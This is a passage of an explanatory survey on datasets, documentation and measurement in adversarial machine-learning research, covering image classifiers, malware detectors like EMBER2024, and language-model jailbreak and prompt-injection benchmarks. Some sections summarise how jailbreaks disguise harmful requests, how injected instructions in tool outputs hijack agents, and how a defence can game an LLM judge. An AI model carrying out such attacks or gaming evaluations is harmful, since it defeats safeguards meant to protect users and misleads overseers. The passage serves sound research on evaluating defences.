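# Datasets in adversarial machine-learning research: provenance, lawful collection and reproducibility

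## What a dataset contributes to a claim of robustness

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters were an early target, because spammers soon learned to reword their messages. Later research covered image classifiers and malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless, and more recently large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A defence is any training method, filter or detector meant to keep a model working properly under attack.

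Anyone who proposes a defence ends up making a robustness claim, and every such claim fits one sentence with four blanks:

> Defence ____ withstands attacker ____ on data ____, to the degree measured by ____.

People tend to leave out the dataset when they repeat a robustness result. They call a classifier "70% robust", as if the figure depended only on the classifier, but changing the data alone can make that description false.

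Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran this experiment on a large scale. Their best classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, labelled 70.7% of the usual test images correctly under attack. They then kept the classifier, attack and measure the same, but replaced the images with ones from four other collections with the same ten classes, and with copies of the test images degraded by fog, blur, noise and similar effects. The score fell to 44.4%, so the claim that the classifier withstands this attack on two images in three does not hold for the replacement images.

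Part of the drop in accuracy under attack occurred because the classifier was less accurate on the new images even without an attack (76.0%, down from 93.2% on the original set). The rest occurred because the attack succeeded more often on the new images. Of the images the classifier labelled correctly without an attack, it still labelled roughly 76% correctly under attack among the original images, but roughly 58% among the new ones.

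The ranking of defences can change too. Two training methods, HAT and AWP, scored 60.9% and 60.1% on the original images, but 35.1% and 38.2% on the changed ones. HAT was unusually fragile to grainy images, losing 46 points under one kind of noise where the average classifier lost 9. Such reversals are the exception, though. Li and colleagues found that scores on the original images predict scores on the new ones well, along a nearly straight line. The standard test set therefore ranks defences fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how robust each one is.

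### The terms, with an example of each

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learning system err. For instance, someone might change the pixels in a photograph of a cat, too faintly for a person to notice, so that a classifier labels it "dog". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample, which means that each one derives from a sample in some dataset.

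A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence without one cannot be properly refuted, because no experiment would count against it. For a malware detector, the threat model might be an attacker who knows the detector completely, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and may alter the file in any way that preserves its malicious behaviour. For images, the threat model usually limits how much each pixel may change. The appropriate limit can depend on the dataset, because a change that preserves what one set of pictures shows may alter what another shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image defences, allows a change of 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet,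 a larger collection. It took these limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the change should never alter what the picture shows.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. For example, some defences hide the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. An attacker who knows that a defence does this can estimate the gradients from the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

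Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under attack, like the 70.7% above. Written out, for a classifier f, test examples x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set Δ of changes open to the attacker:

> robust accuracy = (number of examples i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ in Δ) ÷ n

The dataset is the list of x's and y's, and robust accuracy is an average over that list only. Researchers cannot try every change in Δ for a classifier of realistic size, so they run attacks and count the examples that are still classified correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. For almost all the models they tested, this gave a lower robust accuracy than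 the original paper had reported.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 27 of 100 disguised harmful requests, the rate is 27%. False-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary programs, the rate is 1%.

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again with the original data and code, for example by rerunning a published attack on the same CIFAR-10 test images. Replication means testing the same claim on newly collected data, and a result that can be reproduced can still fail to replicate. Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, for this purpose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes a check on CIFAR-10.1 to guard against classifiers that have merely adapted to the original test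 set, which the field has reused for years.

### Five jobs for data

A study of a defence needs data for five jobs.

1. Training the defence. Adversarial training, one of the commonest defences for images, shows the model attacked examples while it learns. Extra training data help so much that Croce and colleagues mark the leaderboard entries that used them.
2. Tuning it. A filter needs a threshold above which it blocks an input, and its designer has to set that threshold on some data.
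3. Supplying starting points for attacks. An attack on an image classifier starts from an ordinary photograph, an attack on a malware detector from a working malicious program, and an attack on a chatbot from a harmful request that the attacker then disguises.
4. Supplying harmless inputs, to find out what the defence costs its ordinary users.
5. Final testing, which yields the figure that readers remember. It is worth little if there has been leakage, meaning that test data or close copies of them influenced training or tuning.

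In image research, a single dataset often serves several of these purposes. The unmodified CIFAR-10 test images are used as harmless inputs and as starting points for attacks, and the altered versions are used for the final test. For malware and language models, hostile and harmless inputs come from different sources, so researchers have to choose both.

The choice of starting requests directly affects the result. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 language models, using 50 harmful requests that models tended to answer even without any disguise and 50 that models tended to refuse. This mix is sensible for comparing methods because it leaves room for scores to rise or fall, but the resulting average success rate is weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

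The original requests also need to be tested without an attack. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to an average of only 24.8% across 16 attacks that disguised them. The lower figure does not necessarily show resistance, because in matched cases Hong and colleagues found small models that answered the direct request but could not understand the disguised version.

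### Why the harmless inputs matter as much as the hostile ones

A defence can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every input, just as a malware detector can catch all malware by flagging every file. Both handle every hostile input correctly, so no set of hostile inputs, however large or well chosen, can reveal that they also reject harmless ones.

Testing a defence only on attacks can hide the damage it does to ordinary use. Hong and colleagues tested a simple filter on six models reachable only through their providers' interfaces. The filter screens a model's answers for disallowed phrases and for wording that resembles a refusal. It cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of the five defences they could apply to those models, but it also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, from 89.2%.

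Whether a defence appears to cause a loss of performance also depends on the harmless dataset used to test it. Another defence infers the user's prompt from the model's first answer and then runs the model on that inferred prompt. It lowered accuracy on the same questions by 78.5 points but raised refusals by only 5.3 points, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the damage. A third defence, which sends the model several randomly altered copies of each prompt, raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points on five models run locally, but lowered the same models' scores by 13 points or more on open-ended tasks with detailed instructions.

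Scale makes the problem worse in practice, because harmless inputs usually far outnumber hostile ones. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate that scans a million harmless files a day raises 10,000 false alarms a day, however well it detects malware.

### The datasets that recur

A few public collections appear often in this literature. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Experiments on it take little computation, which largely explains its popularity. ImageNet is a far larger collection of full-sized photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with a thousand classes.

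EMBER is the usual starting dataset for malware research. It contains features extracted from Windows program files, but not the files themselves. Researchers can therefore share it safely, but they cannot use it alone to test attacks that must alter a working program.

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are collections of harmful requests for testing whether a prompt can bypass a language model's safeguards, an attack known as a jailbreak. AdvBench is the oldest, and early work with it judged success crudely, by looking for set phrases in the answer. HarmBench includes a model trained to judge whether an answer is harmful. JailbreakBench adds a public leaderboard.

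BIPIA and AgentDojo deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. BIPIA puts the instructions in texts such as emails and web pages. AgentDojo puts them in the output of tools used by an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task.

### What language models changed

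Most of the definitions above were developed for image classifiers and fit language models badly. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older problems had a clear goal (a wrong label), a clear limit (8/255 per pixel) and a clear measure (accuracy on a test set), yet the field still made slow progress on them. With language models, all three are vague. Attackers may type anything, and in some threat models they may even retrain the model.

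Three of the complaints that Rando and colleagues raise concern data. The first is about training data, which developers rarely publish in full. A model's training text may cover much of the internet and repeat the same passage many times, so an outsider who writes a test request cannot tell whether that request, or something very like it, was in the training text. They conclude that a test set truly separate from the training data hardly exists any more.

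Providers also update their systems without announcement, sometimes to block an attack that researchers have just published. Someone who reruns the original requests a month later and gets a different figure cannot know whether the first result was wrong or the system has changed, even with perfect records of the data. Hong and colleagues therefore treat their figures for hosted models as measurements tied to a date.

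Unlike a wrong label, a harmful answer is a matter of judgement, and researchers now mostly leave it to another language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that runs the same judge internally, and blocks every answer the judge marks as harmful, will score as perfectly safe by definition. The judge's verdicts also depend on what it is shown. Hong and colleagues gave HarmBench's judge one fixed set of answers twice, changing only the prompt shown beside each answer. With the attacker's disguised prompts, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the disguises. With the original plain requests, it marked 3% to 18%. For language models, the sentence with blanks therefore needs a fifth blank, for the judge and its instructions.

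Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Position*, with a harsher subtitle to the effect that the field is making no progress on language models. They address objections, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, and that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. They reply to the second objection that average resistance may have improved, but resistance to the best attack has barely changed.

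The measurements of Hong and colleagues suggest that this is too gloomy, at least in part. Under the same 16 attacks, with the same requests and the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful output 38.9% of the time on average and its later GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. The most successful attack reached 94.0% on the older model and 41.8% on the newer. A model that fails 41.8% of the time under one attack is still far from secure, and these were existing attacks, limited to a single exchange and not designed around GPT-5.2's particular safeguards. By the standard Carlini and colleagues set for images, an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

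For work that aims at scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formally defined sub-problems like those that pixel limits once provided. Such problems would make results comparable, whereas Vassilev and colleagues call current findings on defences "routinely incomparable" because papers differ in their assumptions and methods. Comparable results can still be wrong. Image researchers had fixed datasets and exact limits from early on, yet Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that others had quickly shown most proposed defences to rest on faulty or incomplete tests.

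## Recording what a dataset contains and where it came from

The name of a dataset is often not enough to identify the data. EMBER has three editions, for 2017, 2018 and 2024, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. *DeepProv* (2025), a study of finding and repairing faults in neural networks, does not name an edition but describes EMBER as having 600,000 labelled training files, 200,000 unlabelled ones and 200,000 test files, with 2,351 features each. The feature count points to the 2017 edition, because *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,381 for the 2018 format.

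*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) does name the 2018 edition. It reports three blocks of the same sizes, but describes the middle one as validation files (data for tuning) with verified labels. Anyone repeating either experiment must first find out whether those 200,000 files have labels. The total is also uncertain, since the paper counts 1,000,000 files in the 2018 edition, while Joyce and colleagues, who include its creators, list 1.1 million.

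### The fields of the record

A stranger should be able to use a dataset's record to judge what a robustness claim covers and to retest the claim. Ten fields provide most of the information needed.

*Size* means the number of items in total, per class and per split. Readers need these counts to estimate a result's margin of error. A robust accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points if measured on 100 images, and about one point if measured on 10,000.

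A dataset's *composition* is the share of each class and each source in it and, for hostile data, of each kind of attack or malware. Without it, readers cannot tell which cases an average describes. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, ran its robustness tests on 5,000 unpacked programs from EMBER's test set. Packing compresses or scrambles a program so that its contents stay hidden until it runs, and the researchers left out packed programs to avoid corrupted files. The paper reports this choice, so readers know that the results cover unpacked programs, not malware in general.

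A dataset's composition also sets the baseline for judging a score. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes three sets of 462 models that detect packing in malware. Half of the models contain a hidden trigger that makes them misclassify a file. Randomly guessing whether a model contains a trigger would therefore be right half the time, so a method with 60% accuracy would be only slightly better than chance.

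Readers need a dataset's *collection dates and method* to judge claims about new attacks. If a detector is trained on malware from 2024, catching malware from 2023 does not show that it can catch future malware. Without dates, readers cannot tell whether it was tested this way. The collection method determines what the dataset can contain. For example, a collection of jailbreak prompts copied from public forums contains none that attackers kept to themselves.

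An error rate means little without the *label rule*, which specifies who or what assigned each item a label such as "malicious", "harmful" or "cat". If "harmless" meant that one antivirus product found nothing, some of a detector's apparent false positives may be malware that the product missed. For language models, the rule includes the judging model and the text it was given, because that text can reverse the label, as it did in the experiment by Hong and colleagues.

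Authors should also report how they searched for duplicates, how similar two items had to be to count as duplicates, and which parts of the dataset they compared. Without this information, readers can't tell whether 10,000 test files are trivial variants of only 500 programs, in which case a margin of error based on 10,000 is much too narrow. A model can also score well from memory if near-duplicates, items so similar that seeing one reveals the other, appear in both the training and test data.

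The record should list which items belong to each split and state whether the authors divided them at random, by date or by source. Percentages alone are not enough, because two researchers who each set aside a random 20% of the same dataset will get different test sets, and a small gap between their scores may come from that difference.

The *licence* and the *public or private status* determine whether anyone else can test the claim. Data without a licence may be visible to everyone and still be risky to copy, alter or pass on. Status needs a separate entry for each part, since researchers may publish the labels and withhold the files. Status also affects the results for language models, because a developer may have trained on public test prompts. A low attack success rate may then reflect familiarity with the test.

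When two teams get different results on what they believe is the same dataset, they can compare the version and file hashes to see whether their data differ. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes the hash. Anyone can recompute a hash, so it doesn't depend on maintainers remembering to update it, as a version number does. If a record has neither, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against the original claim, because the second team may have used different data.

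### Datasheets, Data Cards and Croissant

Several standard forms exist for such records. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, is a questionnaire. In *Data to Infinity and Beyond*, a study of data sharing in computer security, Crowder, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe it as 57 questions on motivation, composition, collection, cleaning or labelling, use, distribution and maintenance. They found that some questions do not suit most datasets, since even the most reused datasets leave them unanswered. They recommend keeping the relevant questions and adding others. Data Cards record similar information in a fixed template that covers a dataset's origins, basic facts, transformations, experience in use and examples.

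Both forms are meant for human readers, and software can do little with them. Croissant is a machine-readable format. MLCommons (2024), an industry consortium best known for its AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 on 1 March 2024, and version 1.1 followed on 29 January 2026. A Croissant file accompanies the data and lists its files and their fields, so a program can load the dataset without custom code. *Croissant* (2024), the paper on the format, demonstrates it on three large repositories, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML.

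Version 1.1 of the Croissant format gives authors better ways to record permissions and restrictions, according to MLCommons' announcement (2026). It also covers provenance, the recorded history of a dataset. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet with fog, noise and similar damage. One entry records ImageNet as the source, and another the corruption step that produced the copy. Authors can record provenance for a whole dataset or for a single label, including who assigned that label. The same entries would suit a set of adversarial examples, with the attack in place of the corruption step.

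NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a Croissant file for every dataset submitted to its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track (formerly Datasets & Benchmarks). In May, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that the file must now also contain eight "Responsible AI" entries. They cover limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, suitable uses, social impact, whether the dataset contains synthetic data, source datasets, and the steps of collection, cleaning and labelling. The organisers may reject a submission without review if its file is invalid.

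Neither set of rules covers all ten fields:

| Field | Croissant 1.1 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Optional | Not on the required list |
| Composition | Optional | Partly, under biases and limitations |
| Collection dates and method | Optional | Required |
| Label rule | Optional | Required |
| Removal of duplicates | No entry of its own | Only as part of the cleaning steps |
| Splits | Optional, and still experimental | Not on the required list |
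| Licence | Required | Required |
| Public or private status | No required entry | Authors must publish the data on acceptance |
| Version | Recommended | Not on the required list |
| File hashes | Optional, but strongly recommended for datasets with versions | Not on the required list |

A file can therefore pass the NeurIPS checks without a version, a hash or a split, the fields most needed for a reproduction. An entry can also be wrong. The first example in the Croissant specification lists two 32-character strings as SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. The strings are only illustrations, but a program that checked the real files against them would always find a mismatch.

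For a dataset that keeps growing, as a collection of new jailbreak prompts might, MLCommons advises maintainers not to raise the version number when they only add recent data, and tells users to filter by date instead. The same version number can therefore cover different test sets, so a robustness claim on such a dataset has to include a cut-off date.

The NeurIPS entry on suitable uses is the most relevant to adversarial research. Authors must list the uses for which they have evidence that the data measure what they should, and the uses for which they have none. For example, Hong and colleagues, whose requests are half easy and half hard, would list comparing attacks as a use with evidence and estimating everyday risk as a use without it.

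Such entries depend on judgement. In a user study presented at NeurIPS, machine-learning practitioners filled in Croissant entries for ten datasets. They agreed more on the basic entries than on the Responsible AI ones, so two honest authors may well describe the same dataset's limits differently.

Security conferences, where much malware research appears, have focused on whether data are available. Crowder and colleagues report that USENIX Security has required authors since 2025 to publish their code and data or justify withholding them, and that CCS has required authors since 2024 to give reviewers access to both. Committees at several of these conferences examine this material and award badges, such as for working code or for results they reproduced. The committees do not assess the quality of the data, so a paper could earn a badge even if nobody outside the team understands its dataset.

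### The record for EMBER2024

EMBER2024 is a good example because its makers documented it unusually well. They took the files from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. The dataset covers Windows programs (Win32, Win64 and .NET), Android apps (APK), Linux programs (ELF) and PDF documents. Most of the entries below come from Joyce and colleagues, and the licence comes from the dataset's Hugging Face page, *EMBER2024 Dataset*.

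| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size | 3,238,315 files |
| Composition by class | Training and test sets: half malicious and half harmless, in every format and every week. Challenge set: malicious only |
| Composition by format | Each week: 30,000 Win32, 10,000 Win64, 5,000 .NET, 4,000 APK, 1,000 PDF and 500 ELF |
| Collection dates | 64 weeks: files that first reached VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024 |
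| Collection method | A random draw from each week's files, by format and class, until the quota was full; no files over 100 MB |
| Label rule | Harmless: no product detects the file on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. Malicious: at least five products without known ties to one another detect it. The makers discarded all other files |
| Removal of duplicates | The makers discarded a file if its TLSH distance to one already chosen from the same week was 30 or less |
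| Splits | Training: the first 52 weeks, 2,626,000 files. Test: the last 12 weeks, 606,000 files. Challenge: 6,315 files from all 64 weeks |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Public or private status | Public: features, labels, other metadata, trained classifiers and code. Withheld: the files themselves |
| Version | No version number |
| File hashes | MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and TLSH for every file |

The label rule depends on timing. The makers retrieved each file's scan results within 24 hours of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, to give antivirus companies time to update their detection. The challenge set consists of files that no product detected at first but that enough products detected later to make them malicious under the rule. Each entry includes the share of products that detected the file, so a reader who distrusts the threshold of five can roughly test a stricter one.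 The test is not exact because the share does not show which products are related.

The rule discards every file that one to four unrelated products flagged, which removes many of the doubtful cases. A detector's error rate on EMBER2024 therefore applies to files whose status the antivirus industry had more or less settled, and its error rate on all files submitted to VirusTotal may well be higher.

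The quotas also impose limits. The makers set the malicious share at half, and they based the number of files per format on how many they could find. A detector's overall score mostly reflects its performance on Windows programs, which make up 45,000 of each week's 50,500 files. Of the 1,616,000 malicious files in the training and test sets, the makers could assign a family name (a label for related malware, such as WannaCry) to 1,356,182. Twelve families account for 34% of the 1,616,000, so a detector can get a respectable average by doing well on those twelve.

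TLSH, the method for finding near-duplicates, gives similar files similar strings, unlike an ordinary hash. The distance between two strings shows roughly how much the files differ. The makers compared each file only with those already chosen from the same week, so a near-copy of a September training file could enter the test set in October. Readers can notice this because the record includes the phrase "from the same week". They could not have noticed it if the record had only stated "near-duplicates removed".

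The record lists a SHA-256 hash for every file, so the makers can identify even the files they are not free to distribute. They supply code that lets anyone with access to VirusTotal's API download the same files. They also published the code that selects and labels files, so others can collect a new dataset by the same rules and attempt a replication as well as a reproduction.

The version is the weakest field in the dataset's record. Hugging Face lists the last change to the data as 22 August 2025, after the paper appeared in June. Since the first release, the makers have added the output of Capa, a tool that lists what a program can do, but kept the name EMBER2024. A study that cites only the name therefore does not identify which version of the data it used. Researchers can specify the version by reporting the download date and the identifier that Hugging Face attaches to each change.

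### Checking the record by arithmetic

A record with this many numbers contains its own test, because the numbers have to agree with one another. The check takes a few minutes and needs no access to the data. For EMBER2024, the main figures agree:

> Files per week: 30,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 + 4,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 50,500
>
> Training set: 52 × 50,500 = 2,626,000
>
> Test set: 12 × 50,500 = 606,000
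>
> All files: 2,626,000 + 606,000 + 6,315 = 3,238,315

The dates also fit, since 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024 is exactly 64 weeks, counting both ends. Multiplying each format's weekly quota by 52 gives the paper's training figure for that format, and multiplying it by 12 gives the test figure.

The preprint's table of files by format lists 52,000 training files, 12,000 test files and 805 challenge files for PDF documents, but gives their total as 12,805 instead of 64,805. The printed total is the sum of the test and challenge files alone, so whoever added up the row probably left out the training files. The error is harmless because the quotas confirm all the training and test figures.

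The other discrepancy is harder to explain. The text gives a total of 6,315 challenge files, but the counts by format (3,225 Win32, 814 Win64, 805 .NET, 256 APK, 386 ELF and 805 PDF) add up to 6,291, which is 24 fewer.

The larger number has better support, because it appears on the dataset's Hugging Face page and in the project description copied in *EMBER2024*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. It is also the number needed to reach the grand total of 3,238,315. Neither page gives counts by format for the challenge set, so neither shows which count is wrong. The .NET and PDF rows both contain 805, which could be a copying error. If so, one of them should be 829. However, the paper also gives 805 for PDF files in its description of an experiment, though the writers may have taken that figure from the table. The conference's printed version may also differ from the preprint.

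Anyone who downloads the challenge set can resolve the discrepancy by counting the files in each format, since every entry includes the file's format. Until someone does, 6,315 is the safer figure for the whole set, and the counts by format are provisional. The 24-file difference is only 0.4% of the whole set. If all 24 were Android apps, however, there would be 280 apps instead of 256, and a detection rate calculated for that format would use a denominator that was wrong by almost a tenth.

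## Choosing the cases and checking the labels

A dataset can have a complete record and still be a poor test of a defence. Its cases may differ from those the defence will have to handle in use, or its labels may be wrong. Verifying the checksums in the record reveals neither problem.

Sampling bias is a mismatch between the collected cases and the cases that a claim is about. It makes a defence look more effective than it is when the collection leaves out difficult cases. For example, testing a detector only on famous malware cannot show how often the detector misses obscure malware.

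Random label errors in a test set usually lower a good detector's score, because some of its correct answers count as wrong. Errors raise the score when the detector makes the same ones. If researchers train a detector on antivirus verdicts and label the test files the same way, the detector can repeat the antivirus products' mistakes and get credit for them. One-sided errors can also make a defence look more effective, because a judge that misses harmful answers lowers the measured attack success rate of every chatbot it assesses.

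A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an incidental feature that holds in the dataset but not in the world. A detector that relies on such a feature does well on test sets that share the correlation and badly on others. Adobe once released a free malware detector trained on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, most of them parts of Windows. In their paper on the first EMBER dataset, Anderson and Roth (2018) repeat a suggestion that the detector had mainly learned to tell Windows files from other files. When they ran the detector on their own test files, it raised many false alarms and caught little of the malware. Adobe never released the training data, so outsiders cannot check the explanation directly.

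### How common these faults are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) provide the historical baseline in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, presented at USENIX Security in 2022. They checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements with a third reviewer present. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

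Sampling bias was the most common pitfall. According to the journal version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), it was fully present in 60% of the 30 papers and at least partly present in 90%. The figures were 20% for spurious correlation and 10% for label error. The first of these may be too low, because reviewers cannot tell that a model relies on a shortcut if the paper includes no explanation of the model's decisions. The papers were hand-picked as representative examples, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field.

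Language models have since become a new source of labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Eight relied throughout on unchecked labels from a language model, and six did so in part. Spurious correlations affected or probably affected 22 papers, though the reviewers had no explicit evidence for 17 of these. Comparing the two surveys does not show whether practice has improved, because they used different lists of pitfalls.

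### Detectors that learned the app store

Arp and colleagues also measured how much such faults can distort a result. Their Android example uses AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners come from Chinese app stores. Researchers who ignore the source will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

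To test how the source of malicious apps affects detectors, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They then trained and tested a simple classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

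| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Drebin | Share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Opseqs | Share of malware caught | 88.3% | 73.4% |

When all the apps came from one store, Drebin missed 15.4% of the malware, up from 3.6%. Its accuracy reflected little of this decline because ten in eleven apps were harmless, so a detector that labelled every app harmless would have been 90.9% accurate.

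The web address of the Google Play store was one of the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict. The classifier had apparently learned where apps came from, either in addition to or instead of what malware does. An attacker could imitate such a feature with almost no effort.

The shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Malware that has got past Google's checks may also be harder to detect, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Either way, a score on malware from Chinese stores is weak evidence that a detector is robust to malware on Google Play.

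Datasets that follow the standard advice can still have this problem. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, whose makers had taken care over dates and the ratio of malicious to harmless apps. Over the same years, 2014 to 2018, five detectors all scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. APIGraph labelled an app malicious if at least 15 scanners flagged it, while Transcendent required only four. APIGraph also took its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware from VirusShare, a malware collection, the same arrangement that misled Arp and colleagues' classifiers. The datasets also date apps differently, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference matters most.

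### How the selection rule sets the difficulty

Researchers who label files with VirusTotal have to choose how many scanners must agree that a file is malicious. *Maat* (2020) describes these thresholds as ad hoc and notes that the best threshold can change when VirusTotal changes its scanners.

The threshold also decides which malware enters the dataset. For the first EMBER, Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 scanners flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. They called the dataset relatively "easy". A file that more than 40 scanners flag is almost certainly malicious, so the labels are reliable, but it also tends to have obvious signs of malice. A high detection rate on the first EMBER is therefore evidence only of how well a detector finds widely recognised malware.

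EMBER2024 lowered the threshold to five. Joyce and colleagues found that the same classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9971 on the dataset's ordinary test set and 0.5722 on its challenge set of initially undetected malware.

Precision and recall are two shares:

> precision = malicious files flagged ÷ all files flagged
>
> recall = malicious files flagged ÷ all malicious files

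A detector gives each file a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which it flags a file. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly equal to the share of malicious files in the test for one that scores files at random.

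Half of the files in the ordinary test set are malicious, compared with only 2% in the challenge test. The challenge set contains no harmless files, so Joyce and colleagues combined its 6,315 files with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test set. Random scoring would therefore get about 0.5 on the first test and 0.02 on the second.

The effect of the class balance can be worked out for one threshold. When the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, it catches 94.48% of the ordinary malware. Suppose that the challenge files were exactly as easy to catch:

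> Ordinary test: 286,274 malicious files caught, 3,030 false alarms, precision 99.0%
>
> 6,315 equally easy files: 5,966 caught, 3,030 false alarms, precision 66.3%

Precision would fall by a third even though the malware was no harder to detect, so the class balance accounts for part of the drop from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

The class balance does not account for the whole difference. Joyce and colleagues also report the ROC area, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and which class balance does not affect. The ROC area fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542 on the challenge malware, so the classifier put about 15 times as many pairs in the wrong order. The challenge malware must be harder to detect, because the harmless files were the same in both tests.

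A third test suggests that difficulty is the larger factor. Joyce and colleagues combined the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training set. Only 0.9% of the files were malicious, yet the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992. Unless malware from unfamiliar families is easier to detect than ordinary malware, the class imbalance lowered the area by at most about 0.1, and it should lower it less when 2% of the files are malicious.

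The class balance also distorts comparisons between file formats. On the challenge files, the classifier for PDF documents scored 0.7841 and the one for Android apps scored 0.2374. Much of this gap probably comes from the class balance, although Joyce and colleagues call the Android files particularly difficult. Malicious files made up 12% of the PDF test and 1% of the Android test, and the ROC areas were almost identical (0.9066 and 0.9101).

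### When the hardest cases are labelling mistakes

Researchers often make a harder test by keeping only the cases that current models get wrong. This also keeps mislabelled cases, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the images that classifiers get wrong are mislabelled, using 50,000 ImageNet images that people had since relabelled from scratch. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 11% of these 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name, which is what the maker of a hard test wants.

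Choosing cases that a model got wrong can also pick up mislabelled ones, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. Checking the selected cases by hand may prevent this. For ImageNet-A, a published set of hard images, people picked out clear pictures from the images that a model had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Mislabelling could also affect EMBER2024's challenge set. If five scanners flag a harmless file by mistake, a classifier that correctly passes the file appears to have missed malware.

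An attack can also make a correct label wrong, even within the usual limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the best result at the time. People also failed to classify many of the attacked images that this classifier got wrong. Such images make a defence look weaker than it is, and no defence can reach 100% while they remain in the test.

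### When the label is a judgement

With language models, the label is often someone's judgement of whether an attack succeeded. Two people can disagree about the same answer if one checks whether the model complied and the other checks whether the answer would work.

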